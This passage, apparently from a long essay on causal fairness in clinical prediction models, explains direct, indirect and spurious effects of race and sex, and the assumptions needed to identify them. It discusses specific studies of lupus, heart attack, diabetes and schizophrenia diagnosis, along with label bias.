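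The choice of moment also determines what counts as a mediator. Suppose a triage nurse sees a patient and records a pain score, and a cardiologist later reads the chart. In a study of the nurse, the score may be a mediator because the nurse records it after perceiving the patient's race, but in a study of the cardiologist it is already in the file and is held fixed. A hospital could therefore find no direct effect of race on the cardiologist's decisions even though the nurse had recorded Black patients' pain as milder.

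In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that perception doesn't solve the problem, because perceiving someone's race often involves beliefs about other things, such as income or a criminal record. Researchers who control for income must assume either that perceiving race involves no beliefs about income, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann find implausible, or that those beliefs should not count. The second assumption is a moral judgement about which differences in treatment are fair. For example, a clinician might not prescribe a drug to a Black patient because they assume the patient can't afford it. Researchers may miss that assumption if the file states every patient's income.

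Both sides nevertheless accept experiments of this kind as evidence of discrimination. In a well-known American study, researchers sent employers fictitious résumés with names that sounded either Black or White, and the résumés with White names received 50% more callbacks. Weinberger treats the names as signals of race, and he thinks deciding what counts as such a signal takes sociological and moral judgement as well as causal reasoning. Kohler-Hausmann denies that these studies isolate "race alone". She thinks they are persuasive because most people already believe that applicants with those credentials deserve equal treatment. This dispute matters little for a hospital if the report states exactly what the researchers changed in the file.

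### Treating race as a bundle of exposures

Another reply is to break race into parts. In *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions adjusting for confounding*, VanderWeele and Robinson (2014) discuss the joint effect of a person's physical features (such as skin colour), their parents' physical features, their genetic background and their cultural context. They call this interpretation "stronger" because it requires more assumptions, namely that each part could at least hypothetically be changed and that the analyst can control for confounding of all of them.

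This reply keeps both natural effects but defines them as effects of the bundle. The direct effect comes from changing every part of the bundle while the mediators stay as they were, and the indirect effect comes from changing the mediators. No variable can be both part of the bundle and a mediator. If an analyst moves childhood neighbourhood from the mediators into the bundle, the neighbourhood's influence on diabetes counts as direct, except for any part that passes through another listed mediator. Two studies of the same patients could therefore report different direct effects "of race" without either being wrong.

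Kohler-Hausmann doubts that the parts can be changed one at a time, because each has its effect only as part of the whole. For instance, an employer may interpret a high school diploma differently depending on whether the applicant is Black or White.

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, answer that race and its constituents belong in two separate models at different levels of detail. They use the analogy of a bird trained to peck at anything red. We can say that it pecked because the object was crimson or because it was red, and the two explanations don't compete. Redness can be a cause even though nobody can change an object from red to blue without changing its shade. Likewise, they argue, changing race always involves changing its constituents, and this is harmless if the analyst states which constituents count.

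The simpler model is valid only if all the detailed changes that count as the same broad change have the same effect, or nearly the same. Crimson and scarlet meet this condition because the bird pecks at both. Race may not meet it for some clinical outcomes. Skin pigment can affect a pulse oximeter's reading, but a patient's neighbourhood can't. For diabetes, the neighbourhood may matter much more than pigment. In such cases, there is no single effect of race to report, so the analyst has to specify which constituent of race they mean.

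### Equalising a mediator instead

Hu also questions whether the counterfactual is useful. She argues that the health Black Americans "would have had" in some other world is irrelevant to whether the health gap between Black and White Americans is unjust and to how to remedy it. The third reply partly meets her concern, because it is about how much a particular change would shrink the observed gap.

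VanderWeele and Robinson consider a common kind of regression, which predicts health from race and socioeconomic status. They suggest interpreting the coefficient for race as the health inequality that would remain if Black people had the same distribution of socioeconomic status as White people. The hypothetical intervention gives each Black person a socioeconomic status drawn at random from the White distribution and leaves race unchanged. In their *Rejoinder* (2014) to commentators, they add that the meaning of the coefficient depends on whether the analyst controls for socioeconomic status early or later in life.

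Jackson and VanderWeele developed the idea into a general method in *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017). *Choosing an Optimal Method for Causal Decomposition Analysis* (2021) applies this kind of analysis to a health gap between Black women and White men. It estimates how much of the gap would disappear, and how much would remain, if Black women's exposure to childhood abuse were reduced to the level of White men's.

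In the invented chest-pain example, let G be a value drawn at random from the men's recorded symptoms, and let Y(G) be the outcome for a patient whose recorded symptoms are set to G. Then:

- Reduction in the gap: E[Y(G) | X = x0] − E[Y | X = x0]
- Remaining gap: E[Y | X = x1] − E[Y(G) | X = x0]

Before age is added to the example, the model flags 22% of women and 44% of men. If typical chest pain were recorded as often for women as for men, it would flag 28% of women, and the gap would shrink from 22 percentage points to 16.

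These happen to equal the indirect and direct effects with men as the baseline, but the remaining 16 points are a difference between actual men and actual women, whatever its cause. With age added to the example, the observed gap is 24 points. Equalising symptoms still removes 6 points, but 18 now remain, and 2 of those are due to age.

Whether those 2 points belong in the disparity is a judgement about fairness. *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research* (2019) recommends that analysts make this judgement explicit by listing the "allowable" covariates, which define the disparity and the intervention. If age is allowable, the analyst compares men and women of the same age and assigns each woman symptoms drawn from men of her age, which leaves 16 points. Other covariates, perhaps income, may be needed to estimate the effect of symptoms on the outcome even though they are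 not allowable. Some older methods adjust for all covariates in the same way, so they can describe an intervention that nobody concerned with equity would choose.

Like this approach, interventional effects use random draws, so they need no claim about what a particular woman's symptoms would have been as a man. The interventional direct effect is E[Y(x1, G0)] − E[Y(x0, G0)], where G0 is a random draw from the symptoms that patients would have as women. In the example it is 0.14, the same as the natural direct effect. But like the natural effects, it still involves changing the patient's sex from x0 to x1, so random draws alone don't answer Kohler-Hausmann's objection.

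She also objects to equalising mediators. She asks why the relationship between race and health would stay as it is now if Black and White Americans had the same distribution of wealth and neighbourhoods. This is a strong objection to predictions about such a large social change, but a weaker one when a hospital wants to know what would happen if clinicians asked every patient the same questions about chest pain.

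### Changing the field in a fixed model

Most of these difficulties disappear when the outcome is the output of a trained model. The model is a function f(x, w, z) of the sex field, the clinical record and the confounders. When an analyst changes only the sex field and reruns the model, modularity holds by construction, because the software accepts any combination of entries. Averaged over the women's records, the difference

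f(x1, w, z) − f(x0, w, z)

is a natural direct effect of the field on the score for those women.

A clinician can't assess the same patient twice in this way, because she would remember the patient. Researchers have to randomise across clinicians or cases and can estimate only an average effect, whereas with a model they get both scores for every patient.

The difference between the scores is well defined, but it may not mean much. Changing the sex field can produce a record of a man with a past pregnancy, unlike any in the training data, and the model will still return a score. If sex is not among the inputs, the difference is always zero, even when the model can infer sex from the rest of the record.

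The indirect effect on the model's output is harder to define because it depends on the record a woman would have had as a man. The analyst can avoid that problem by replacing the women's records with records drawn from men of the same age. In the chest-pain example, the direct effect of 14 percentage points and the indirect effect of 8 both describe the model correctly under any view of what sex is. Calling the 8 points an effect of sex also requires the claim that being a man rather than a woman causes the difference in recorded symptoms.

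### Sex and gender as separate causes

Part of the ambiguity about sex comes from using one variable for both physical features and their social meanings. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use "sex" for physical features such as chromosomes, hormones and gonads, and describe gender as the social meanings and practices associated with them. They point out that Pearl labels the variable in his Berkeley graph "Gender", although they think "Sex" better captures what researchers mean by it.

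Clinical models can contain both biological and social effects of sex. Biologically, sex affects muscle mass, which affects creatinine and, through it, the MELD score for liver patients. Socially, whether a clinician perceives a patient as a man or a woman can affect the diagnosis, as in the lupus experiment. That experiment changed only the sex that clinicians saw on the file, so hormones or chromosomes can't explain its result.

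Differences between men and women in patient records can reflect both biology and how clinicians diagnose disease. Kashyap and colleagues report that men make up between 4% and 22% of diagnosed lupus patients. Biology could explain their low share, but so could clinicians overlooking the disease in men. A causal model with a single variable for sex attributes both effects to that variable, and if neither passes through a listed mediator, it counts both as part of the direct effect.

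### What the recorded fields contain

Analysts rarely observe sex, gender or race in any of these senses, because they have only a database field to work from. Kashyap and colleagues used the records of about 5.3 million patients from Columbia University's medical centre, along with billing data for 25 million patients in 11 states from Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Both datasets list gender as male or female without stating whether the entry was reported by the patient or assigned at birth, and this may vary from patient to patient. For a transgender patient, self-report and assignment at birth can give different entries, and the entry that suits the creatinine route may not suit the route through the clinician's perception.

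Neither dataset shows how a patient's race was determined. The Columbia race field has seven values: American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian, Black, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, White, Other and Missing. The Medicaid field has only Black, White and Missing, so it has no separate category for Asian patients. Kashyap and colleagues estimate effects only for Black patients compared with White patients.

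How the race field was filled in determines which of the replies it can support. A patient's own answer is closer to the bundle of ancestry and upbringing, while a clerk's guess is closer to perceived race. The guess may also depend on the patient's circumstances. Kohler-Hausmann cites research by Aliya Saperstein and Andrew Penner, who found that the race others assign to Americans changes over time, with successful people more likely to be reclassified as White and unsuccessful people as Black. If hospital clerks do the same, a patient's poverty or poor health could affect the recorded race. The supposed mediator would then cause the attribute, but the definitions of the direct and indirect effects assume that the attribute causes the mediator.

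## Sorting clinical variables into a causal graph

Whether a difference counts as direct, indirect or spurious depends on which variables the analyst treats as mediators and which as confounders. A causal graph of the whole patient record would settle this, but the record has too many variables for anyone to draw one. With 768 clinical variables, the analyst would have to decide for each of 294,528 pairs whether one variable influences the other, and in which direction.

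### The Standard Fairness Model

Plečko and Bareinboim avoid most of this work by sorting the variables into four groups, an arrangement they call the Standard Fairness Model:

- X, the sensitive attribute
- Z, the confounders, which X does not influence
- W, the mediators, which X may influence
- Y, the outcome

Arrows run from X and Z to both W and Y, and from W to Y. X and Z may also share unrecorded causes. In one example, courts in Florida use an algorithm to predict whether people on parole will reoffend. Race is X, age and gender are Z, and W contains juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge.

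An arrow only means that an influence is possible, so the assumptions are expressed by leaving arrows out. The assumptions here are that X does not influence Z and that no two groups except X and Z share a hidden cause.

The analyst doesn't have to draw any arrows within Z or W. Plečko and Bareinboim proved that two detailed graphs always give the same total, direct, indirect and spurious effects if they group the variables the same way. Suppose W contains high blood pressure and kidney disease, each of which can cause the other. At each level of the confounders, the calculation uses only the shares of Black and White patients who have both conditions, either one alone, or neither, and those shares are the same whichever condition came first.

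This works because the whole of W changes together when X changes. An analyst who wants the effect through kidney disease alone still needs the arrows inside W. Someone also has to sort the variables, which can be contentious. Plečko and Bareinboim's definition gives zip code as an example of a confounder. That is hard to accept when X is race, because housing segregation has made where Americans live depend partly on their race.

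### Fitting a health record into four groups

Kashyap and colleagues turned the model into a template for health records. X is race or gender, and Y is the diagnosis. Z contains other demographic details, illnesses the patient already had at the start of a visit or hospital stay, and how often and in what ways the patient uses care. W contains the rest of the record. They tried the template on four prediction tasks, each among patients already at risk.

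| Diagnosis (Y) | X | Z | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | Gender | Race, days of contact with care per year | 768-number summary |
| Lupus | Gender | As for heart attack | 768-number summary |
| Type 2 diabetes | Race | Gender, days of contact with care per year | 768-number summary |
| Schizophrenia | Race | Gender, ten visit frequencies by setting | 1,570 features, such as counts of conditions and tests |

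The 768 numbers come from a foundation model, a large general-purpose model trained to predict the next entry in a patient's record. The foundation model condenses each patient's history into these numbers, and a simpler model uses them to predict the diagnosis.

Kashyap and colleagues argue that the template removes the need for causal knowledge specific to each case. It spares the analyst from drawing hundreds of thousands of arrows, but the numerical summary makes the sorting harder to check. No single number represents chest pain or creatinine, so nobody can check whether sex influences each item in W. The lists of confounders also omit age. If the summary contains information about age and the men in the records are older, the analysis counts differences due to age as an indirect effect of sex, when they are spurious.

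Researchers using the same data can classify the same variable differently. Two studies compare Black and White patients in MIMIC-IV, a database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (Plečko, Secombe and colleagues, 2025) studies deaths and treats chronic illness as a mediator. *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (Zhang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) studies ventilation and treats chronic illness as a confounder, because patients had it before they reached intensive care. If Black patients arrive with more chronic illness, any resulting difference is indirect in the first study and spurious in the second. Treating chronic illness as a confounder makes more sense if "race" means race as intensive-care clinicians perceive it than if it means race from birth.

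### Visit frequency as confounder or mediator

The most debatable choice in Kashyap and colleagues' template is treating visit frequency as a confounder. They do this because records rarely describe a patient's social conditions, such as access to care and trust in it. These conditions affect how often people see a doctor, so visit frequency can serve as a proxy for them.

But race may influence access to care, and Kashyap and colleagues cite research on racial disparities in access. If it does, visits per year are a mediator and do not belong in Z. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* similarly notes that socioeconomic position may be a confounder at birth but a mediator in adulthood. By the same reasoning, an adult's visits per year are more plausibly a mediator than a confounder.

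Visits also affect what ends up in the record. Zink, Luan and Chen (2024), in *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance*, examined nearly thirty self-reported conditions. Health records were less reliable for people who had delayed care or had trouble affording it. A model predicting type 2 diabetes also missed more cases in this group.

In an invented diabetes example, half of the patients are Black and half are White, and for simplicity nothing else in the record matters.

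| | White (x0) | Black (x1) |
|---|---|---|
| Share who visit often | 60% | 40% |
| Diagnosis rate among those who visit rarely | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis rate among those who visit often | 20% | 24% |
| Overall diagnosis rate | 16% | 18% |

Among patients who visit equally often, the diagnosis rate is 4 percentage points higher for Black patients. Frequent visits raise the rate by 10 points for everyone, but the share of patients who visit often is 20 percentage points lower among Black patients, which lowers their overall rate by 2 points. The only question is how to classify this 2-point reduction.

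| Percentage points | Visits as confounder | Visits as mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 4 | 4 |
| Indirect effect | 0 | −2 |
| Spurious effect | −2 | 0 |
| Total effect | 4 | 2 |
| Observed gap | 2 | 2 |

Race has no indirect effect if visits are classified as a confounder, but if they are classified as a mediator, race reduces diagnoses through access to care and the total effect is half as large. A hospital looking for missed diabetes among Black patients would overlook the effect through access to care if it classified visits as a confounder and examined only the direct and indirect effects.

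The direct effect is the same in both columns because frequent visits add the same amount to the rate for Black and White patients. If the rate for Black patients who visit often were 30%, the direct effect would be 7 points with visits treated as a confounder and 7.6 points with visits treated as a mediator. The first figure is weighted by the whole population's mix of visits, and the second by the White patients' mix.

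Whether a variable is classed as a confounder or a mediator could matter a good deal in Kashyap and colleagues' schizophrenia data, where the direct effect is 1.8 percentage points and the spurious effect is −1.6. Gender and the ten visit frequencies are the only variables treated as confounders. If race influences visit frequency, some of the spurious effect may be indirect.

Leaving visits in Z can also distort the direct effect. Suppose race and unrecorded poor health both influence visits. Black patients who come often despite worse access may then be sicker than White patients who come equally often. Comparing patients with the same number of visits would attribute some of that sickness to race.

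Moving visits to W also has a drawback, because Z would then contain no proxy for the social conditions patients grew up in. Ideally, childhood circumstances would go in Z and later visits in W, but hospital databases seldom record childhood circumstances. Without them, an analyst can at least report the effects under both sortings.

### What the data must satisfy

Even when the variables are sorted correctly, an effect is identifiable only under further assumptions. The first, consistency, is that a patient's recorded values equal their potential outcomes under the attribute and mediator values they actually have. The others are listed below, where ⊥ means "is independent of" and "| Z" means "among patients with the same confounders".

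- **No unmeasured confounding of the attribute:** W(x) ⊥ X | Z and Y(x, w) ⊥ X | Z. Nothing outside Z influences both race and the mediators, or both race and the outcome.
- **No unmeasured confounding of the mediators:** Y(x, w) ⊥ W | X = x, Z. Within each group, nothing outside Z influences both the mediators and the outcome.
- **Overlap:** P(X = x | Z = z) > 0 for both groups, and P(W = w | X = x1, Z = z) > 0 wherever P(W = w | X = x0, Z = z) > 0. Every kind of record that occurs in the baseline group also occurs in the comparison group.
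- **Cross-world independence:** Y(x1, w) ⊥ W(x0) | Z. The mediators that a patient would have under x0 tell us nothing more about the outcome they would have under x1 with mediators w.

Together these give the nested average in terms of observed quantities:

E[Y(x1, W(x0))] = Σ E[Y | X = x1, W = w, Z = z] · P(W = w | X = x0, Z = z) · P(Z = z),

where the sum runs over all values of w and z. If x0 stands for White patients, the analyst takes the average outcome of Black patients with each kind of record. The weights are how common that record is among White patients with the same confounders.

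The first assumption is fairly safe for sex, since few things influence both a baby's sex and its later health, although selection into hospital records can violate it. The assumption is much less safe for race. The Boston database has no measure of socioeconomic status, for example, so Plečko and colleagues could adjust for it only in their Australian data.

The second assumption probably fails most often, because clinicians know things that a database lacks. Suppose the earlier chest-pain figures are diagnosis rates, so that 10% of women without typical chest pain and 40% of women with it are diagnosed, compared with 20% and 60% of men. The formula gives an indirect effect of 8 percentage points. But suppose also that clinicians ignore chest pain and judge the severity of disease from a heart scan missing from the data.

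Suppose the patients are ranked by severity. If they were all women, the most severe 40% would have typical chest pain, and clinicians would diagnose 40% of those patients and 10% of the rest. If they were all men, the most severe 60% would have it, and clinicians would diagnose 60% of those patients and 20% of the rest. The records would look the same as before and the total effect would still be 22 points, but the indirect effect through chest pain would be zero. Analysts can put bounds on the error from such a hidden cause, but they can't tell from the data alone whether there is one.

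Overlap also fails easily in a detailed record, because the more detail W includes, the closer it comes to determining the patient's sex or race. For example, the formula would require the average outcome of men with a past pregnancy, but no man's record contains one.

No experiment could check cross-world independence, because it concerns one patient under two conditions at once. Assuming independence gives a nested average of 0.36. Without that assumption, the average could be anything from 0 to 0.60, depending on how the two potential outcomes are related in individual patients. This would be true even if researchers could assign both sex and chest pain at random and confirmed every rate in the example.

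Analysts often assume cross-world independence without stating it. *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects* (Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson, 2019) uses a standard type of causal model in which the unrecorded influences on each variable are independent of those on the others. This condition implies cross-world independence, as *Graphical models for mediation analysis* explains. Malinsky and colleagues also show that an effect can be identifiable for a whole population but not for a subgroup.

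Estimating effects on a trained model's output requires fewer assumptions. If the analyst has all the model's inputs, no hidden cause can link the mediators to the score, and cross-world independence holds because the inputs fully determine the score. The analyst still has to assume that nothing outside Z influences both the attribute and the mediators.

### When a single route cannot be separated

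Suppose a hospital accepts that race influences visits, and wants to know how much of the racial gap in diabetes diagnoses is mediated by glucose tests. Frequent visitors are more likely to have a test on record, and more likely to return so that a clinician can confirm the result. The hospital wants to include the first path (race → visits → test → diagnosis) and exclude the second (race → visits → diagnosis).

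Write V for visits and T for the test, and assume that race affects testing only through visits. The effect is

E[Y(x0, V(x0), T(V(x1)))] − E[Y(x0)].

It requires knowing how often each patient would visit as a White person, V(x0), and as a Black person, V(x1). The records show how common frequent visits are in each group, but not how many patients would visit often in both cases.

This can change the answer considerably. As before, 60% of patients would visit often if White and 40% if Black. Suppose 80% of frequent visitors and 20% of other patients have a test, and clinicians diagnose diabetes in 25% of tested frequent visitors and in nobody else. If everyone who would visit often as a Black patient would also do so as a White patient, the effect through testing is −3 percentage points. If whether someone would visit often as a Black patient is unrelated to whether they would as a White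 patient, it is −5.4 points. The total effect is −4 points in both cases, so the remaining route contributes −1 point in the first and +1.4 in the second. More data of the same kind would not show which assumption is right.

Avin and colleagues called a variable like visits a "recanting witness", after a witness who retracts earlier testimony. The attribute directly affects such a variable, which lies on both a path the analyst has chosen and one the analyst has excluded. They proved that in a graph without hidden variables, a path-specific effect is identifiable if and only if there is no recanting witness. *Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments* (2026) extends this rule to exposures and mediators that recur over time. Visits also recur, and each year's visits can affect both that year's tests and the next year's visits.

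The simplest solution is to treat visits and tests as one group of mediators, which gives their joint effect but not the share due to testing. The effects along some single routes are also identifiable. In the earlier heart-attack graph, sex affects chest pain, and both affect whether a clinician orders a troponin test. The data can determine the effect along the direct route and the effect along the route that passes only through the test order, but they can determine only the combined effect of the two routes that begin with chest pain.

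One way around the problem is to replace one of the witness's two values with a random draw, as the recanting-twin effects in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* do. This makes the effects identifiable but slightly changes what they measure. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) deals with unmeasured witnesses, and *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) also allows for other unmeasured confounding. Both papers use proxies, which are measured variables that carry information about the hidden ones. Their methods target the route that avoids the witness, so they would not separate the two routes that begin with visits.

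Zhang and colleagues study a path of this identifiable kind, from race through oximeter readings to ventilation. In their graph, other measurements, such as breathing rate and blood tests, can influence the oximeter readings. The researchers keep these measurements at the values they would have if the patient were Black and change only the oximeter readings, so no variable needs two values at once.

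Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is no longer identifiable if the oxygen readings and the other measurements share a hidden cause. Severe lung disease could be one, since it lowers blood oxygen and speeds up breathing. The paper's confounders include general scores for chronic illness and for the patient's condition before intensive care, but these may not capture how badly the lungs are failing.

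## Deciding which pathways are acceptable in a clinical setting

Suppose an analyst finds that 3 percentage points of a gap in predicted risk come from the direct effect of sex. Whether a model should keep those 3 points depends on what produces them, which the calculation doesn't show.

### Questions to ask about a pathway

Four questions help to judge a pathway:

- Does it carry a real difference in disease risk?
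- Does it carry an error by a clinician or a device?
- Would using it bring patients care that suits them?
- Is the cause of the difference itself an injustice?

Poverty raises the risk of diabetes, and discrimination is one reason that Black Americans are more likely than White Americans to be poor. The pathway from race through poverty to diabetes is therefore unjust, but it also helps clinicians identify who is likely to become ill. Counterfactual fairness would block this pathway, along with every other effect of race. But patients whose risk comes from injustice need prevention as much as anyone else, so the injustice is a better reason to tackle poverty than to lower their risk scores. A pathway through device error is easier to judge. If a pulse oximeter misreads oxygen levels in Black patients, carrying that error into a model's predictions benefits nobody.

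*Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)*, by Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues, reports the conclusions of a panel of 14 experts on when clinical prediction models should use race. The panel distinguished decisions in which the patient wants an accurate estimate from those in which the patient wants a favorable one. A man deciding whether to have a prostate biopsy wants an accurate estimate of his risk, because both too much and too little testing can harm him. Someone who needs a transplant wants a high place on the list, even if the estimate behind it is inaccurate.

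For decisions like the biopsy, the panel would allow race in a model only if it adds information that other available variables lack and the addition is statistically robust and large enough to change some patients' decisions. For rationing, the main consideration is whether including race reduces disparities. The same direct effect of race could therefore be acceptable in a score that informs a biopsy but not in one that ranks patients for a scarce drug.

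Ladin and colleagues doubt that causal definitions of fairness are practical, because records alone rarely identify causes and prediction needs only correlations. But their own advice still calls for some causal judgement, since they ask developers to check whether race adds information to a model because clinicians diagnose Black patients differently, rather than because Black patients have more disease.

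Kashyap and colleagues chose which effects to reduce by comparing their estimates with known disparities.

| Diagnosis | Effects they chose to reduce | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lupus | Direct | Clinicians diagnose men less often on identical symptoms |
| Heart attack | Direct and indirect | Clinicians miss heart attacks in women, whose symptoms differ |
| Type 2 diabetes | Direct and indirect | They read the direct effect as overdiagnosis of Black patients |
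| Schizophrenia | Direct first, then spurious | Clinicians overdiagnose Black patients, and access to care differs |

The clinical evidence supports some of these choices better than others.

### Lupus

Lupus is about nine times as common in women as in men. *Effect of race and sex on lupus diagnosis in primary care* (Howren, Tran and colleagues, 2026) gives figures from American registries of 128.7 cases per 100,000 women and 14.6 per 100,000 men. Suppose a set of symptoms is 200 times as common in people with lupus as in people without it, whatever their sex. By Bayes' theorem, a woman with those symptoms has about a 20% chance of having lupus, and a man about a 3% chance. A score with no direct effect of sex would give them both the same probability, so it would be wrong for at least one of them.

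But clinicians also seem to miss lupus in men. Howren and colleagues gave 1,031 American primary care doctors a written case of a patient with fevers, joint pain, fatigue and sensitivity to sunlight, and randomly assigned the patient's race and sex. When asked for three possible diagnoses, 70% of the doctors included lupus if the patient was a woman and 58% if a man. The share ranged from 55.3% for a White man to 72.2% for a Black woman. After the doctors saw laboratory results typical of lupus, 68% diagnosed it if the patient was a woman and 60% if a man.

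Howren and colleagues suspect that the doctors relied too heavily on the base rates used in the calculation above, though one could defend the use of those rates. Listing lupus as a possibility has little downside, and 79% of the doctors who listed it ordered the standard antibody test, compared with 53% of those who did not. A man whose doctor doesn't think of lupus is less likely to have the test, and if he isn't tested, his record will show no lupus.

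Most of the difference in lupus rates between men and women is probably due to disease rather than missed diagnoses. If doctors in practice were 58/70 as likely to detect lupus in a man who has it as in a woman who has it, correcting for this would raise the men's figure from 14.6 to about 18 per 100,000, and lupus would still be seven times as common in women. This estimate is rough, because one written case can't establish how often doctors miss real patients. Kashyap and colleagues have good reason to reduce the direct effect, but a model with no direct effect would ignore a real difference in risk.

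### Heart attack

The evidence that clinicians miss heart attacks in women is strong. The University of Leeds' *Heart attacks in women more likely to be missed* describes a study of the British heart attack register. Among patients with a complete blockage of the main artery, women were 59% more likely than men to get a wrong initial diagnosis, and among those with a partial blockage, 41% more likely. *Females at a Clear Disadvantage with Postoperative Myocardial Infarction Symptoms* reports a survey in which surgeons read about a patient who became unwell at night after an operation. At the first question, 55.6% of those with a male patient mentioned a heart attack, compared with 32.0% of those with a female patient. By the end of the survey, the figures were 86% and 80%, so most surgeons also reached the diagnosis for the woman, but later.

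The difference in chest pain between men and women is small, although different symptoms are the usual explanation for women's lower diagnosis rate and would make it an indirect effect. *Trends in comorbidities and risk factors of patients*, based on a German registry of first heart attacks, found typical chest pain in 87% of men and 86% of women. A review, *Sex disparities in STEMI pathophysiology*, reports chest pain in 92.4% of younger men and 88.3% of younger women. Even if chest pain raised the chance of a diagnosis by 50 percentage points, a 4-point difference would lower women's diagnosis rate by only 2 points.

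Women do report more additional symptoms, such as nausea and back pain, and these may distract clinicians from the chest pain. The figures also cover only recognised heart attacks, so they leave out women who went undiagnosed because their symptoms were unusual. Even so, clinicians may respond differently to men and women who report the same symptoms. *Gender disparities in delayed angina diagnosis* also suggests this for angina, the chest pain caused by narrowed heart arteries. Among Americans with angina, the odds of being undiagnosed were 2.61 times as high for women as for men after adjustment for age, race, education and other factors.

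A hospital can't always judge the direct and indirect pathways separately. Troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, is an example. The upper limit of its normal range is about twice as high in men as in women, so a single limit for both sexes can overlook damage in women. *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome* (Lee, Ferry and colleagues, 2019) reports on 48,282 patients in ten Scottish hospitals that switched to a more sensitive test with a limit of 16 ng/l for women and 34 ng/l for men. The switch raised the number of women with detected heart damage by 42% and the number of men by 6%. With separate limits, sex directly affects the result, and this corrects an error in the pathway through troponin that a rule against direct effects would bring back.

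According to the World Heart Federation's *A new definition of heart attack will help improve the diagnosis* (2026), the new international definition of a heart attack reinforces the use of separate limits for women and men. However, Bima (2025), in *Clinical implications of sex-specific upper reference limits for high-sensitivity cardiac troponin I*, found that a single limit was about equally accurate for both sexes. Separate limits changed the diagnosis of only 27 patients (0.4%), adding 12 women and removing 15 men, and introduced differences in accuracy between the sexes. Detecting heart damage also doesn't ensure that patients are treated. After the Scottish hospitals switched to separate limits, 15% of women with heart damage had a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 34% of men.

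### Type 2 diabetes

Black Americans develop type 2 diabetes more often than White Americans. Ladin and colleagues describe a model built from the records of 1.1 million people with prediabetes, whose blood sugar is raised but not yet in the diabetic range. Black patients were about 35% more likely than White patients to develop diabetes. A ten-variable version of the model that left out race underestimated Black patients' risk, and adding race corrected this. Kashyap and colleagues report that several older diabetes scores also underestimate risk in Black patients, probably because they leave out social and economic conditions.

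Yet Kashyap and colleagues interpret the direct effect in their data, 1.4 percentage points, as overdiagnosis of Black patients, and set out to reduce it. The research they cite shows that diabetes is more common in Black people, not that doctors misdiagnose it. Diabetes is also diagnosed with a blood test, which leaves less room for interpretation than symptoms do. Any error is probably underdiagnosis, since doctors tend to underdiagnose disadvantaged groups, as Ladin and colleagues point out. A model with no direct effect could therefore underestimate Black patients' risk in the same way as the older scores.

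The direct effect here probably stands in for things the record lacks, such as income, diet and neighbourhood. If hospitals recorded them, race would be less necessary in the model. Ladin and colleagues recommend collecting such variables more routinely. Until hospitals do, they must choose between using race as a crude substitute and accepting scores that are too low for Black patients.

### Schizophrenia

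Schizophrenia is the strongest case for treating a direct pathway as unacceptable. Kashyap and colleagues cite studies that found overdiagnosis in Black patients and traced it to how clinicians interpret mood symptoms. Hallucinations and delusions also occur in severe depression and bipolar disorder, and no blood test can distinguish these disorders, so the diagnosis can depend on how much weight a clinician gives to a patient's mood. A misdiagnosed patient can spend years on the wrong drugs while the mood disorder goes untreated.

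In the Medicaid data, the direct effect of being Black is 1.8 percentage points among patients already diagnosed with psychosis. Some of this could be real, since poverty or discrimination may raise the risk of schizophrenia in ways the records don't capture. The diagnoses are also unreliable for everyone. An outside check of the method for identifying schizophrenia from such records found it correct for 77% of patients with at least three years of earlier data, and 69% without that requirement.

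Closing the direct pathway would not remove all of the error. Suppose a clinician mistakes a Black patient's depression for early schizophrenia and prescribes an antipsychotic. The prescription is then a mediator, and even a model that excludes race will raise the patient's score because of the prescription. The same pathway also carries useful information about patients who do have schizophrenia, so a developer can't simply delete prescriptions from the model.

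### When the recorded diagnosis is biased

In each of these diseases, the model learns from recorded diagnoses rather than from the disease itself. Let D be the true disease and Y the recorded diagnosis. Among patients with the same confounders and mediators,

P(Y = 1 | X = x) = s(x) · P(D = 1 | X = x) + f(x) · P(D = 0 | X = x),

where s(x) is the share of true cases that clinicians diagnose in group x, and f(x) is the share of patients without the disease whom they wrongly diagnose. The records reveal only the left-hand side. Suppose clinicians have diagnosed an invented disease in 20% of Black patients and 16% of otherwise similar White patients, and have made no mistakes with the White patients. Several histories fit.

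| What clinicians did with Black patients | True rate, Black | True rate, White | True direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made no mistakes | 20% | 16% | 4 points |
| Wrongly diagnosed about 5% of those without the disease | 16% | 16% | 0 points |
| Missed a fifth of the cases | 25% | 16% | 9 points |

A model that fits the records well has a direct effect of 4 points in every row. Depending on the row, an accurate model would have to keep that effect, remove it or more than double it. Collecting more records of the same kind would not show which row is correct.

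In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) represent label bias with a causal graph. An arrow runs from the true condition to the recorded label, and the label is biased if the sensitive attribute influences it through anything other than that condition. Checking a model against a biased label hides the label's error, and giving the model the patient's race can make the problem worse because the model can then learn that error more precisely.

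One example is a program that selected American patients for extra care based on their predicted healthcare costs. The model predicted costs well for both Black and White patients. But Black patients had more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score, because unequal access to care reduced spending on them at the same level of need. Researchers exposed the problem by comparing the scores with a second measure of need, the number of chronic conditions.

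A second measure helps only if it doesn't share the first one's error. In the Scottish troponin trial, two doctors reviewed the files of only those patients whose troponin exceeded the limit for their sex. They decided whether each patient had had a heart attack, and a third doctor settled disagreements. This gives a much better label than a diagnosis made on a busy ward, but the doctors couldn't find heart attacks that the limit had missed.

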